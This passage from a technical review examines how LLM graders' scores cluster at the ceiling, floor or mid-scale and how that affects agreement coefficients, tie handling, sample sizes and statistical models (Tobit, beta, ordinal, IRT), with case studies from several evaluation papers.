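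Skewed scores have a similar effect on coefficients that correct agreement for chance. Suppose a grader and a person each pass 96 of 100 answers. They fail no answers in common, so they agree on 92. Krippendorff's alpha, a common coefficient of this type, is about −0.04, because two raters who each pass 96% of answers at random would agree roughly as often. Gwet's AC2 estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.91.

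Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared graders for legal research tools at Bloomberg and recommend AC2 for this reason. They consider alpha misleading when scores are skewed. But in the example above, the grader missed all four answers that the person failed, so the near-zero alpha is more useful to a developer who wants to catch bad answers.

### Tie tolerances

Some evaluators treat two scores as tied if they differ by less than a set tolerance. This makes sense for a grader that gives one answer 0.981 and another 0.979, since the difference probably means nothing. Deutsch and colleagues choose the tolerance that gives the highest pairwise accuracy on the test data, so that metrics with continuous scores can also predict ties in human ratings.

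The best tolerance depends on the data. For Chinese-to-English translation, a tolerance chosen on the 2021 data did not carry over to the 2022 data. Deutsch and colleagues suspect this is because people tied 23% of pairs in the first year and 41% in the second. Tolerances also don't produce a consistent ranking. With a tolerance of 0.05, a score of 0.90 ties with 0.94, and 0.94 ties with 0.98, but 0.90 and 0.98 don't tie.

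A single tolerance can also affect graders very differently. In *SVGFaith*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested graders that score how faithfully a computer-drawn image follows its text prompt. They used 1,327 pairs of images in which human annotators had chosen a winner, and counted a grader as right only if it scored the winner higher by more than the tolerance.

The first grader was Qwen3.5-122B, a large vision-language model that rated each image from 1 to 5. The second was SVGFaith-Score, the paper's own metric, which averages a model's probabilities that the image meets each requirement in the prompt. The third was PickScore, a model trained on human preferences whose scores vary by only a few hundredths.

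| Tolerance | Five-point grader: ties / accuracy | SVGFaith-Score: ties / accuracy | PickScore: ties / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9% / 75.4% | 0% / 89.8% | 2.5% / 83.3% |
| 0.01 | 17.9% / 75.4% | 2.8% / 88.0% | 36.2% / 60.5% |
| 0.05 | 17.9% / 75.4% | 12.7% / 81.2% | 98.2% / 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 17.9% / 75.4% | 21.3% / 74.8% | 100% / 0% |

The five-point grader's results stay the same because Liang and colleagues divide its ratings by 5, so two different ratings are always at least 0.2 apart. PickScore's accuracy drops to zero, although it puts no more pairs in the wrong order than before. At a tolerance of 0.1, the five-point grader is slightly more accurate than SVGFaith-Score, but only because the tolerance removes small differences between SVGFaith-Score's scores and none between the grader's ratings.

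Most of the five-point grader's failures are ties. It put only 6.7% of pairs in the wrong order, and was right on 91.8% of the pairs it separated. At a tolerance of 0.01, SVGFaith-Score separated many more pairs and was right on 90.5% of those. If each tie counts as half right, SVGFaith-Score's lead at that tolerance shrinks from 12.7 percentage points to 5.1. The test set also favours graders that rarely tie, because Liang and colleagues removed the 620 pairs that most annotators called a tie.

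### How many answers a comparison needs

Comparisons between systems use averages, which can differ even when most individual answers tie. Suppose the answers of two systems have normally distributed quality with the same spread, and the better system's average is 0.1 standard deviations higher. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If the grader reports quality exactly, the number of answers needed from each system is

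n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1²,

or about 1,570. For pass-or-fail scores with pass rates p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

| Score | Averages of the two systems | Answers needed per system |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quality | 0.1 standard deviations apart | 1,570 |
| Pass or fail, near 50% | 48.0% and 52.0% | 2,460 |
| Pass or fail, near 90% | 90.0% and 91.6% | 4,800 |
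| Pass or fail, near 98% | 98.0% and 98.4% | 14,400 |

The difference in quality is the same in every row. Near 98%, answers from the two systems tie about 96% of the time, but the remaining 4% are enough to separate the averages if the sample is large. With 14,400 answers from each system, the weaker one fails about 288 times and the better one about 225.

The number needed is roughly 1,570 divided by the square of the correlation factor. A factor of 0.80 gives about 2,460. If half the answers are at the ceiling but the grader reports the quality of the others exactly, the factor is 0.86 and the number needed is about 2,140.

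Compression also makes equal improvements look unequal. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations raises the pass rate by four percentage points on questions where half the answers pass, but by less than half a point where 98% pass. A developer might wrongly conclude that the change helped mainly with hard questions. In simulated two-factor experiments, Šimkovic and colleagues found that floor and ceiling effects hid both the overall effect of a factor and interactions between factors. In some cases, the estimate was biased and a stronger ceiling made the wrong conclusion more certain.

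More data won't correct the ranking if the scoring rule favours the worse system. Suppose system A has an average quality of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1.3, while system B has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the pass mark is −1, 80% of A's answers pass and 84% of B's do, because A gives more very bad answers despite its higher average. Whether the pass rate ranks the systems wrongly depends on whether the developer thinks excellent answers make up for failures.

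### Pairing by question

When two systems answer the same questions, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends subtracting one system's score from the other's on each question and testing the differences. This removes the variation that comes from some questions being easier than others.

Suppose two versions of a system answer 500 questions. Both pass 440 and both fail 20. The new version alone passes 28, and the old version alone passes 12. The versions tie on 92% of the questions, and the new version averages 93.6% to the old version's 90.4%. A test that treats the two sets of scores as unrelated gives a p-value of about 0.06. A sign test on the 40 questions where the versions differ gives about 0.02.

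Adding 500 questions that both versions always pass would halve the gap between the averages, from 3.2 points to 1.6, but would leave the sign test unchanged. The evaluator would pay to grade these questions without learning anything about which version is better.

If the two systems' scores on the same question have a correlation of r and the same spread, pairing multiplies the number of questions needed by 1 − r. With r = 0.5, pairing reduces the number needed with exact scores from 1,570 to 785. But pass-or-fail scoring also lowers r. If the underlying qualities correlate at 0.5 and half of the answers pass, the scores correlate at only 0.33, so pairing reduces the number needed from 2,460 to about 1,640.

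A language model may also give different answers each time it is asked the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this noise from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. It finds that in controlled experiments, averaging repeated answers, together with pairing, can make it possible to detect differences several times smaller. Repetition helps less with a saturated grader, because when an answer scores 1 on every run, the runs after the first add no information.

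Many published comparisons don't account for noise properly. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for testing such comparisons, notes that a two-point gap between models on a few thousand questions is often within the noise. In its reanalysis of one public comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard are not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Its own analysis resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent.

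Pradhan and colleagues compared two legal RAG systems on 117 questions. GPT-4o graded each answer ten times, and they used the majority verdict. Because some scores were extremely skewed, they chose the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a paired test that ranks the differences in score by size and doesn't assume a normal distribution. The usual version of this test discards ties, so if the systems had tied on 90 questions, it would have used only the other 27.

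### Differences that graders miss

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested whether LLM graders detect the significant differences that human judgments show between search systems. They used two public test collections with 43 and 54 queries. They built an ideal ranking of the search results for each query from the human relevance labels, then made five worse versions by swapping some of the best results with some of the worst. The six rankings form 15 pairs, and the difference within every pair is statistically significant under human judgments.

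Three Gemini models that graded the same documents put three of the 15 pairs in the wrong order on the first collection and one on the second. Gemini 1.5 Pro also missed a difference between two real search systems. On a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1, the systems scored 0.731 and 0.673 with human judgments, a highly significant difference, but 0.916 and 0.881 with the model's judgments, a difference that was not significant.

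The higher averages and the smaller gap are consistent with compression near the ceiling. Balog and colleagues also confirm that LLM graders are more lenient than people, but they didn't test whether this leniency caused the missed differences. The graders also preferred search systems built on language models, and this preference would distort the results even if scores had no upper or lower limit.

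Agreement between graders and people on the ranking of systems depended heavily on which systems were included. For the three Gemini models, Kendall's tau was either 0.60 or 0.87 on the six artificial rankings. It fell to between 0.03 and 0.14 when Balog and colleagues added the real systems. Adding systems more often raises the coefficient, because very good and very bad systems are easy to tell apart. Neither set of coefficients shows whether a grader can distinguish the two systems a developer is choosing between.

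### Tobit models

Statistical models can partly correct for the compression. The simplest correction is to transform the scores before testing them. In simulations, Šimkovic and colleagues found that this worked best when the transformation matched the process that produced the scores. But the logit transformation can't be applied to scores of exactly 0 or 1 without changing them first, because their logits are infinite.

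Tobit models keep the extreme scores and usually assume that the underlying quality is normally distributed. The fit uses the height of the normal curve for each score inside the range and, for a score of 1, the probability that the quality is 1 or higher.

*Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression* (Wang and Li, 2025) extends this approach to paired scores. These need a special model because the two underlying values are related, and common software for Tobit regression handles only one limited outcome at a time. Wang and Li explain that ignoring a ceiling makes the average and the variance too low. They cite a review of psychology and education research in which more than 57% of articles with t-tests ignored floor or ceiling effects.

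Correcting for a ceiling can change an estimate substantially. *Mood changes of children and adolescents in dance classes* analysed 4,059 mood ratings after class, of which 28.8% were at the maximum of 7. In an ordinary multilevel model, each extra point of mood before class predicted an extra 0.28 points after it. In a Tobit model, which accounts for the ceiling, it predicted an extra 0.63. Some of this increase may be because the two models also handled repeated ratings from the same child differently.

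Wang and Li distinguish ceiling effects from true values at the limit. A person who drinks no alcohol has a true score of zero, with nothing below it to estimate. The same distinction applies to a faithfulness score of 1. If the aim is to measure the share of supported claims, 1 is the true value and a Tobit model is inappropriate. If the score stands in for general quality, some answers may well deserve more than 1, but using a Tobit model then requires an assumption about how far above 1 they would be.

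*Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects* also warns about assuming that the underlying response is continuous and that its true ceiling lies just beyond the scale. Single-level Tobit models did not fix the problem in one type of analysis of change, but multilevel ones appeared to work under specific assumptions. The paper advises choosing a measure without floor or ceiling effects where possible, because "design trumps analysis in most scenarios".

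### Beta and ordinal models

Zero-one-inflated beta regression estimates the probability of a 0 and the probability of a 1, and fits a beta distribution to the scores in between. It doesn't assume any quality beyond the limits. A system's average score is the probability of a 1 plus the probability of an in-between score multiplied by the average of the in-between scores.

Reporting the shares of 0s and 1s separately from the average of the other scores can reveal differences that a single average doesn't show. Suppose system A scores 1 on 60% of answers, 0 on 5%, and averages 0.8 on the rest. System B scores 1 on 50%, 0 on 5%, and averages 0.9 on the rest. A has more perfect scores, but B has the higher overall average, 0.905 compared with 0.88.

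The beta distribution fits verdict ratios poorly when there are few claims. With three claims, for example, the only possible scores between 0 and 1 are 1/3 and 2/3. If the evaluator has stored the number of claims, a binomial or beta-binomial model is a better choice because it can give more weight to ten supported claims out of ten than to one out of one.

Ordinal models suit ratings such as 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes one for LLM graders. Each answer has a position on an underlying scale with no upper or lower limit, and estimated cutpoints divide that scale into the possible ratings. The logit of the probability of a rating of j or lower is c_j − φ, where c_j is the cutpoint above rating j and φ is the answer's predicted position. The distances between cutpoints can differ, so the step from 4 to 5 can represent a larger or smaller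 change in quality than the step from 2 to 3.

The prediction can depend on which system wrote the answer, which grader rated it and how long the answer is. This lets an evaluator estimate the difference between two systems while allowing for a strict or lenient grader. It also puts differences near the ceiling on the same scale as differences elsewhere. A gain of 0.5 on the underlying scale raises a 60% share of top ratings to 71%, and a 95% share to 97%.

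The model assumes that a change in system or grader shifts the underlying position by the same amount for every rating. This would be wrong for a grader that is strict with bad answers but generous with good ones. Dubois and colleagues illustrate the model with simulated data, so their examples show how to use it but not how well it fits real graders.

### Why models can't order tied answers

These models may recover the average difference between systems, but they can't show which of two tied answers is better. *Modeling Floor Effects in Standardized Vocabulary Test Scores* gives the example of two students who both score zero on a test although their abilities may differ. Without other information about the students, a Tobit model estimates the same ability for both.

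A model with more predictors can assign different estimates to tied answers, but without any new evidence about those answers. Suppose systems A and B both score 1 on a question, and A did better on the rest of the test. The model will estimate a higher quality for A's answer because of A's other answers. A developer choosing which of the two answers to show the user would learn only that A is usually better.

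### Item response theory and the TVD-MI study

Item response theory, a family of models from educational testing, uses the pattern of scores across many questions to estimate ability. In the Rasch model, its simplest form, the logit of the probability that system i gets question j right is θ_i − b_j, where θ_i is the system's ability and b_j is the question's difficulty. If all the systems answer the same questions, those with the same number of right answers get the same ability estimate, whichever questions they passed. If they answer different questions, passing half of a hard set gives a higher estimate than passing half of an easy set. The model assumes that a single ability for each system explains all its scores. If a system passes every question, its best-fitting ability is infinite, so the evaluator needs an extra assumption or harder questions to get a finite estimate.

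Robertson (2025), in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, applied such a model to scores between −1 and 1 from TVD-MI, a method that needs no reference answers. An LLM grader sees two responses and decides whether they came from the same source. A system's score on a question is the rate of correct "same source" decisions minus the rate of false ones, averaged over comparisons with all the other systems. The main dataset had 30 system configurations and 200 summarisation tasks, and two others covered translation and peer review.

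About 2% to 3% of the scores were exactly −1 or 1. The logit and the probit, a similar transformation based on the normal curve, are infinite at those extremes, so Robertson clipped all scores to the range from −0.99 to 0.99 before applying either one. The clipping point is arbitrary but affects the result. A score of 0.99 becomes 0.995 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its logit is 5.3. Clipping at 0.999 instead would have given a logit of 7.6.

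Robertson argues that these scores need no transformation, because ability minus difficulty already describes them well. The test checks whether the gap between two systems is the same on two different questions. The median discrepancy was 0.08 to 0.15 for the original scores and 0.44 to 0.59 after the logit transformation. This comparison exaggerates the original scores' advantage. The logit turns each unit on the original scale into at least two, so discrepancies would roughly double even if the model fitted equally well.

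Prediction errors on scores left out of the fitting give a fairer comparison, and they were almost the same. The typical error was 0.121 with no transformation, 0.122 with the probit and 0.123 with the logit. With only 33% of the scores, the untransformed model ranked the systems almost exactly as it did with the full training data, with a Spearman correlation of 0.97.

Because so few scores were at the limits, the choice of transformation made little practical difference. The study doesn't show how the models would perform on scores from a grader that gives 0 or 1 80% of the time. In that case, the clipping point would determine most of the transformed values.

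## How often scores sit at the extremes

The share of scores at 0 and 1 varies widely, even when the same grader scores the same answers. *CCRS* (Muhamed, 2025) tested RAG systems by giving each answer five different scores. It reports how often each score was 0 or 1, along with each score's tie rate and discriminative power.

### Five scores for each answer

The test set, BioASQ, has 4,719 biomedical questions with expert answers. Muhamed built six RAG systems by combining two retrievers with three small language models. One retriever matches keywords and the other compares embeddings. Each passes 20 passages from medical research papers to Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B or Llama 3.2 3B, which writes the answer.

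A larger model, Llama 3 70B, graded every answer on five measures, using a separate prompt for each. It gave scores from 0 to 100, which Muhamed rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Question relevance is how well the answer addresses the question. Contextual coherence is whether the answer follows from the retrieved text without contradicting it. Information density is the balance between brevity and detail. Answer correctness is factual agreement with the expert's answer, and information recall is how much of the expert's essential information the answer includes.

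The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest figure among the six systems.

| Score | At 0 | At 1 | Tie rate | System pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question relevance | 1–5% | 65–85% | 46–74% | 14 of 15 |
| Contextual coherence | 4–23% | 8–17% | 23–41% | 11 of 15 |
| Information density | 0.3–4% | 3–4% | 21–33% | 11 of 15 |
| Information recall | 10–22% | 2–5% | 15–18% | 13 of 15 |
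| Answer correctness | 7–13% | 0% | 16–17% | 12 of 15 |

By the 15% convention, question relevance has a ceiling effect in all six systems. Coherence and recall have floor effects in the four Llama systems but not in the two Mistral ones.

Most answers got a perfect score for relevance, but very few did for density. The same model graded the same answers on both, so the difference comes from the prompts and the qualities they describe. An answer can probably earn full marks for relevance just by sticking to the question. The density prompt reserves 100 for an answer that is "optimally concise and informative", and a slightly better balance is nearly always possible.

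The zeros account for much of the difference between systems. With the embedding retriever, the Mistral system averaged 88.6 points out of 100 for coherence and the Llama 3 8B system averaged 69.3. Of the Mistral answers, 4% scored 0, compared with 21% of the Llama answers. Without the zeros, the averages would be 92.3 and 87.8, so the gap would shrink from 19 points to less than 5.

Few of these zeros can be due to empty answers, because the density prompt also requires a 0 for an empty answer, and only 1.7% of the same Llama system's answers scored 0 for density. Muhamed suggests that the Llama models more often contradicted the retrieved text or added things it didn't contain.

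### Many ties and significant differences

Question relevance had both the most ties and the highest discriminative power. In the Mistral system with the embedding retriever, 85.4% of answers had a perfect score, which implies a tie rate of at least 0.854², or 73%. The observed rate was 73.5%, so nearly every tie was between two perfect scores. In the system with the fewest perfect scores, 64.9% of answers had one, which implies a tie rate of at least 42%. The observed rate was 46%.

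Muhamed tested the differences between systems by shuffling the six systems' scores within each question 10,000 times and recording the gap between the highest and lowest averages each time. A real gap between two systems counted as significant if fewer than 5% of the shuffled gaps were at least as large. Relevance scores differed significantly between every pair of systems except the two Llama systems with the embedding retriever, which had perfect scores on 71.2% and 71.6% of their answers.

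The large test set helped in detecting the difference between the two Mistral systems, which was 2.6 points in average relevance. Their scores had standard deviations of 18 and 15 points. Without pairing scores by question, an evaluator would need about 670 answers from each system for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and a developer with 200 questions would probably miss it.

Using a score with fewer ties doesn't always reduce the number of questions needed. Detecting the difference in information recall between the same two systems would take about 1,250 answers from each. For Mistral and Llama 3 8B with the keyword retriever, it would take about 100 answers using recall, compared with 230 using relevance. The number needed depends on how far apart the two systems are on each quality, as well as on how many answers get the same score.

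Muhamed had no human ratings to compare with, so the study can't show whether the significant differences are correct.

### An effective ceiling near 0.3

No answer got a perfect score for correctness, but this is mostly a result of the formula:

answer correctness = 0.7 × exact match + 0.3 × grader's score.

Exact match is 1 if the answer is identical to the expert's and 0 otherwise. The experts' answers are often full sentences, such as a list of the genes involved in a disease with a comment on how people inherit it. A RAG system will almost never reproduce such an answer word for word, and without an exact match the highest possible score is 0.3, even if the grader finds no errors.

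The highest score in every system was 0.307, which the published formula can't produce, because an answer gets at most 0.3 without an exact match and at least 0.7 with one. A unit error would explain this. If the code scored answers out of 100 but added 0.7 points for an exact match instead of 70, an exact match with full marks from the grader would get 0.7 + 30 = 30.7 points. Muhamed attributes the lack of perfect scores to the weight on exact match and the difficulty of the subject.

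The score has an effective ceiling near 0.3, and many answers are close to it. In both Mistral systems, the top quarter of answers scored at least 0.285, which corresponds to 95 or more out of 100 from the grader. Their average of 0.21 corresponds to about 70, so it doesn't mean that most answers were wrong.

Multiplying every score by 0.3 doesn't affect ties or significance tests, which is why correctness scores could still separate 12 pairs of systems. But it makes the share of scores at exactly 1 useless as a measure of the ceiling. For weighted scores, a better measure is the share at or near the highest value that answers can realistically reach.

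### Verdict ratios for the same answers

Muhamed also graded the answers with RAGChecker, a framework that splits texts into claims and checks whether one text supports the claims in another. Its faithfulness score is a verdict ratio like the one in Ragas. Precision is the share of claims in the system's answer that the expert's answer supports, and recall is the share of claims in the expert's answer that the system's answer supports.

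| RAGChecker score | At 0 | At 1 | Tie rate | Averages, out of 100 | System pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 3–12% | 65–74% | 44–54% | 81.9–91.3 | 12 of 15 |
| Recall | 12–18% | 20–23% | 9–10% | 48.0–53.7 | 12 of 15 |
| Precision | 11–21% | 31–38% | 13–20% | 55.8–58.2 | 3 of 15 |

Faithfulness is a verdict ratio and question relevance is a holistic score, but both are saturated in much the same way. Faithfulness still separated 80% of the system pairs, while precision, which had far fewer ties, separated only 20%.

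Precision's low discriminative power doesn't necessarily make it a bad metric, because the six systems may be about equally precise. Their average precision scores were within 2.4 points of each other, while individual scores had a standard deviation of about 38 points. With that much spread, an unpaired comparison with 4,719 questions reliably detects gaps of about 2.2 points or more. Three pairs of systems had gaps that large, and precision separated the same number of pairs. The verdicts may instead be too noisy to reveal a difference, and only independent ratings could settle which explanation is right.

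In one system, 58% of the precision scores were at the extremes, with 38% at 1 and 20% at 0. Because these scores were split between the two ends, the tie rate was still under 20%.

The zero scores for faithfulness suggest that claims in the same answer often fail together. The Llama 3 8B system with the keyword retriever averaged 82.5, which is 17.5 points short of a perfect score. Answers with no supported claims accounted for 11.9 of those 17.5 points. This pattern would also appear if many answers contained only one claim.

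### Clusters inside the scale

Counting only the scores at the extremes would miss most of the clustering in the coherence scores. In the Mistral system with the embedding retriever, 15% of answers scored 1 and 4% scored 0. Those two groups alone would produce a tie rate of 2.5%, but the observed rate was 41%. The lower and upper quartiles of that system's scores were both 95, so at least half of the answers scored exactly 95. This largest cluster is just below the ceiling, and it fits the idea that graders favour a few round numbers.

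Scores can also cluster in the middle. *SpatialChain* (Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested nine vision-language models on 899 questions about where objects are in photographs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each model's reasoning with a structured description of the photograph and graded its faithfulness from 0 to 1. Sousa and colleagues were looking for shortcuts, which they defined as correct answers whose reasoning scored 0.5 or less.

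They then varied the threshold. The table shows the share of correct answers that count as shortcuts for four of the models.

| Model | 0.4 or less | 0.5 or less | 0.6 or less | 0.7 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1-9B | 0.3% | 45.3% | 45.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 2.9% | 22.2% | 22.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 24.6% | 24.6% | 32.4% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 29.6% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 62.2% |

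The jump between 0.4 and 0.5 shows that about 45% of GLM-4.1-9B's scores were at or just below 0.5. If all of these were exactly 0.5, they alone would produce a tie rate of at least 20%, even with almost no scores at the floor.

Sousa and colleagues point out that shortcut rates barely change between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6. But if they had defined a shortcut as "less than 0.5" instead of "0.5 or less", most of the shortcuts would have disappeared and the ranking of the models would have changed. GLM-4.1-9B has the third-highest shortcut rate of the nine models at a threshold of 0.5 and the second-lowest at 0.4.

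Sousa and colleagues defend including 0.5 because the grader often gives that score to reasoning that only restates the question. In one case, the question was whether a teddy bear was to the right of some bears hanging from the ceiling, and the model's reasoning only asserted that it was. The grader gave this 0.5, while human annotators gave it an average of 0.30. With the same prompt, GPT-5.6 graded more strictly, which raised every model's shortcut rate, for example from 22% to 47% for the fine-tuned Qwen model. But it ranked the nine models similarly (Spearman correlation 0.88).

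### High scores for wrong solutions

These counts don't show how many answers deserved an extreme score. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) could judge this better in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* because they knew which answers were right. They collected research-level mathematics problems with ten solutions each. For each problem, an expert wrote one correct solution, and language models wrote four correct and five wrong ones.

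Four language models graded the same solutions from 1 to 10 using the same prompt, which reserves a 10 for solutions that are completely correct and rigorous. Scores from the two Qwen models were concentrated near 10, especially those from the larger model, while scores from the two GPT-OSS models were spread across the scale, so the difference must come from the graders. Half of the solutions were wrong, which also makes a strong concentration near 10 hard to explain by the quality of the solutions.

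Both Qwen models scored 53% of the wrong solutions above their own average for the problem. The shape of the distribution may partly explain this. If most scores are near 10 and a few are very low, more than half will be above the average.

The ceiling affected the ranking of solutions less than one might expect from the histograms. The table shows how often a correct solution scored higher than a wrong one, with ties counted as half, and how often the top-ranked solution was correct. Random scores would give about 50% in both columns.

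| Grader | Distribution of scores | Correct above wrong | Top solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | Near 10 | 69.5% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | Near 10 | 65.8% | 61.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Spread out | 71.4% | 67.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Spread out | 69.0% | 72.1% |

The larger Qwen model did slightly better than the smaller GPT-OSS model at ranking correct solutions above wrong ones. It was worse at choosing a single best solution, where ties and near-ties at the top would cause the most errors. But four graders that also differ in size and training are too few to show that the ceiling caused this.

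Son and colleagues also averaged each solution's score over 64 runs. Averaging can separate solutions that would often tie in a single run, since one may average 9.8 and another 9.5. A developer who runs the larger Qwen grader once per answer should therefore expect more ties than these results show.

### Zeros that may be correct

A very high share of scores at one end can be reasonable. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (Tatar and Şener, 2026) used two commercial models to estimate the probability that a research abstract is relevant to a scientific claim. Each of the 300 claims had a pool of 100 abstracts, containing every abstract labelled relevant and a random selection of others.

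OpenAI's model scored 97.5% of the 30,000 pairs of claims and abstracts exactly 0, and 0.6% exactly 1. Only 339 pairs, or 1.1%, are labelled relevant, though some of the others may be relevant too, because the labellers didn't check every pair. Still, most randomly chosen abstracts have nothing to do with a given claim, so a perfect scorer could have given nearly as many zeros.

The same model gave fewer zeros when the abstracts were closer to the topic of the claim. Tatar and Şener also tested it, with the same instructions, on the top 50 results from an embedding search of the full collection. The share of exact zeros fell to 78.4%, although only 2% of these pairs are labeled relevant.

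Ties at 0 do little harm if they only affect documents at the bottom of the ranking. To check this, Tatar and Şener put tied abstracts in 100 different random orders and recalculated nDCG, a measure of ranking quality from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. In the random pools, the OpenAI model's nDCG ranged from 0.942 to 0.955. The other model, Jev, scored 0.979, so the order of tied abstracts doesn't explain the OpenAI model's lower score.

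Jev never gave exactly 0 or 1, but it also produced ties. With the top 100 search results, 22% of Jev's pairs of scores were tied, compared with 74% for the OpenAI model. Jev's scores took 99 distinct values and the OpenAI model's took 101, which match the number of two-decimal values from 0.01 to 0.99 and from 0.00 to 1.00. Both models therefore probably round to two decimals, with Jev's scores limited to the narrower range. If so, Jev's lowest possible score is 0.01, and the share of its scores at exactly 0 would be zero however many abstracts it rated completely irrelevant.

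### Graders that avoid the ends

Some graders use the ends of the scale too rarely. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, tested LLM graders on the clock-drawing test, which clinicians use to screen for cognitive impairment. Patients draw a clock face showing ten past eleven, and their drawings are scored from 0 (unrecognisable as a clock) to 5 (an accurate clock).

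Zhang and colleagues chose 597 drawings with almost equal numbers at each human score from 0 to 5, so a grader that matched the human scores would give a 0 or 5 about a third of the time. GPT-5 gave a 5 to only 22 of the 100 drawings that people had scored 5, and a 4 to 60 of them. Of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, it gave 35% a 0 and 59% a 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 even less often, to only three of the 100 drawings that people had scored 5.

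The percentage of scores within one point of the human score, a common measure of agreement, conceals this problem. GPT-5 was within one point for 92% of drawings, about the same as the 91% for the best image model that Zhang and colleagues trained for the task. But a one-point error can matter at the ends of the scale, because a grader that gives a 1 where humans gave a 0 understates the most severe impairment.

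Zhang and colleagues conclude that the graders systematically avoid extreme scores. But some movement towards the middle is unavoidable, because any error on a drawing that deserves a 5 has to be downward. The comparison with the trained image model helps to allow for this. Errors towards the middle made up 34.0% of GPT-5's scores and 25.6% of the trained model's, so GPT-5 does tend more towards the middle, but by less than its results at 0 and 5 alone suggest.

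The results at the two ends may also have different causes. GPT-5 gave a 0 to 35% of the drawings that deserved it and to only two of the drawings that deserved a 1, so it could tell the two groups apart to some extent but tended to avoid the lowest score. At the top, it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 and to 22 that deserved a 5. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that GPT-5 can give the top score but withholds it from drawings that deserve it. The same numbers would result if GPT-5 couldn't tell a 4 from a 5.

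Changing the prompt greatly affected how often GPT-5 used the top score. Of the drawings that deserved a 5, GPT-5 gave that score to 52% when the prompt included 30 example drawings, five for each score. When Zhang and colleagues instead removed the medical language and described the task as judging image quality, the figure fell to 5%. In both cases, errors still tended towards the middle of the scale, as they did in a separate set of 386 drawings from Thailand. Zhang and colleagues suggest that human feedback during training may have taught models to avoid extreme ratings, but they didn't test this.

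### Comparing rates across studies

The share of top scores depends on the answers as well as the grader. Suppose a fraction q of the answers deserves the top score. If the grader gives that score to a fraction s of the deserving answers and a fraction f of the others, the total share at the ceiling is

qs + (1 − q)f.

If a grader gives the top score to 90% of the answers that deserve it (s = 0.9) and 30% of those that don't (f = 0.3), it gives the top score to 84% of all answers when 90% deserve it, and to 36% when only 10% do. Two graders of very different quality can also give the top score equally often. If 80% of answers deserve the top score, a fairly good grader with s = 0.9 and f = 0.2 gives it to 76% of them all, the same share as a useless grader that gives it to 76% of answers at random.

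The grading scale can also affect how close the average score is to the maximum. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on 13 numerical scales, with otherwise identical prompts, and converted the scores to a range from 0 to 100. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the average converted score was 97.4 for the scale from 0 to 5, 93.3 for 0 to 100, and 88.3 for 0.3 to 0.7.

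How much a high average reveals about the number of perfect scores depends on the scale. If the grader uses only whole numbers from 0 to 5, each imperfect answer loses at least 20 points when scores are converted to a 100-point scale, so an average of 97.4 means that at least 87% of the answers got the top score. If the grader scores directly from 0 to 100, an average of 93.3 is possible without any perfect scores.

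Unusual endpoints can hide a ceiling. When scores on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2 were converted to a 100-point scale, an average of 82% across six benchmarks were more than 10 points away from their reference values. A likely reason is that the grader treated 7 as the top score, which converts to 80. Many answers could then share the grader's highest score without any reaching the official maximum of 7.2.

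The rates in this section show that large clusters of scores occur at the top, at the bottom and in the middle of the scale. For the reasons above, the rates can't be averaged into a typical share of extreme scores or used to rank the graders. Comparisons within a study are better evidence about causes because fewer things change at once.

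## Comparisons with human ratings and known errors

A cluster of perfect scores is correct if careful readers also find nothing wrong with the answers. *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case from tests of its own implementation of four Ragas metrics in the programming language R.

### Answers that people also rated as perfect

In one study, researchers built three question-answering systems, based on an anatomy textbook, a policy brief about social media in education, and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Each system answered 30 questions. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers and also graded them. Two people rated the same answers without seeing the grader's scores or each other's. They could rate relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1.

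Both people gave every answer about anatomy and social media a 1, the top score on the three-point scale, so even a perfect grader's scores would all have been at the ceiling. Rehman and colleagues made this likely by writing the questions themselves and using only ones that the document could answer. The scale also contributed, since an answer got a 1 if it addressed the question directly and gave the requested information.

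The grader's relevance scores were averages of cosine similarities, so Rehman and colleagues rounded them to the nearest of the three human scores. The counts in the last column below can be calculated from the published averages, errors and agreement rates.

| Document | Average from people | Average from the grader | Answers the grader scored below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook | 1.000 | 0.950 | 3 of 30 |
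| Social media brief | 1.000 | 0.883 | 6 of 30 |
| *Alice* | 0.958 | 0.917 | 4 of 30 |

The grader appears slightly strict, but it could not have appeared lenient in the first two rows, because no score is higher than 1. In the third row, the two averages differ by only 0.04, but the published statistics imply that the grader gave a 1 to the one clearly bad answer, which both people had given a 0. All four of the grader's low scores went to answers that both people had given a 1.

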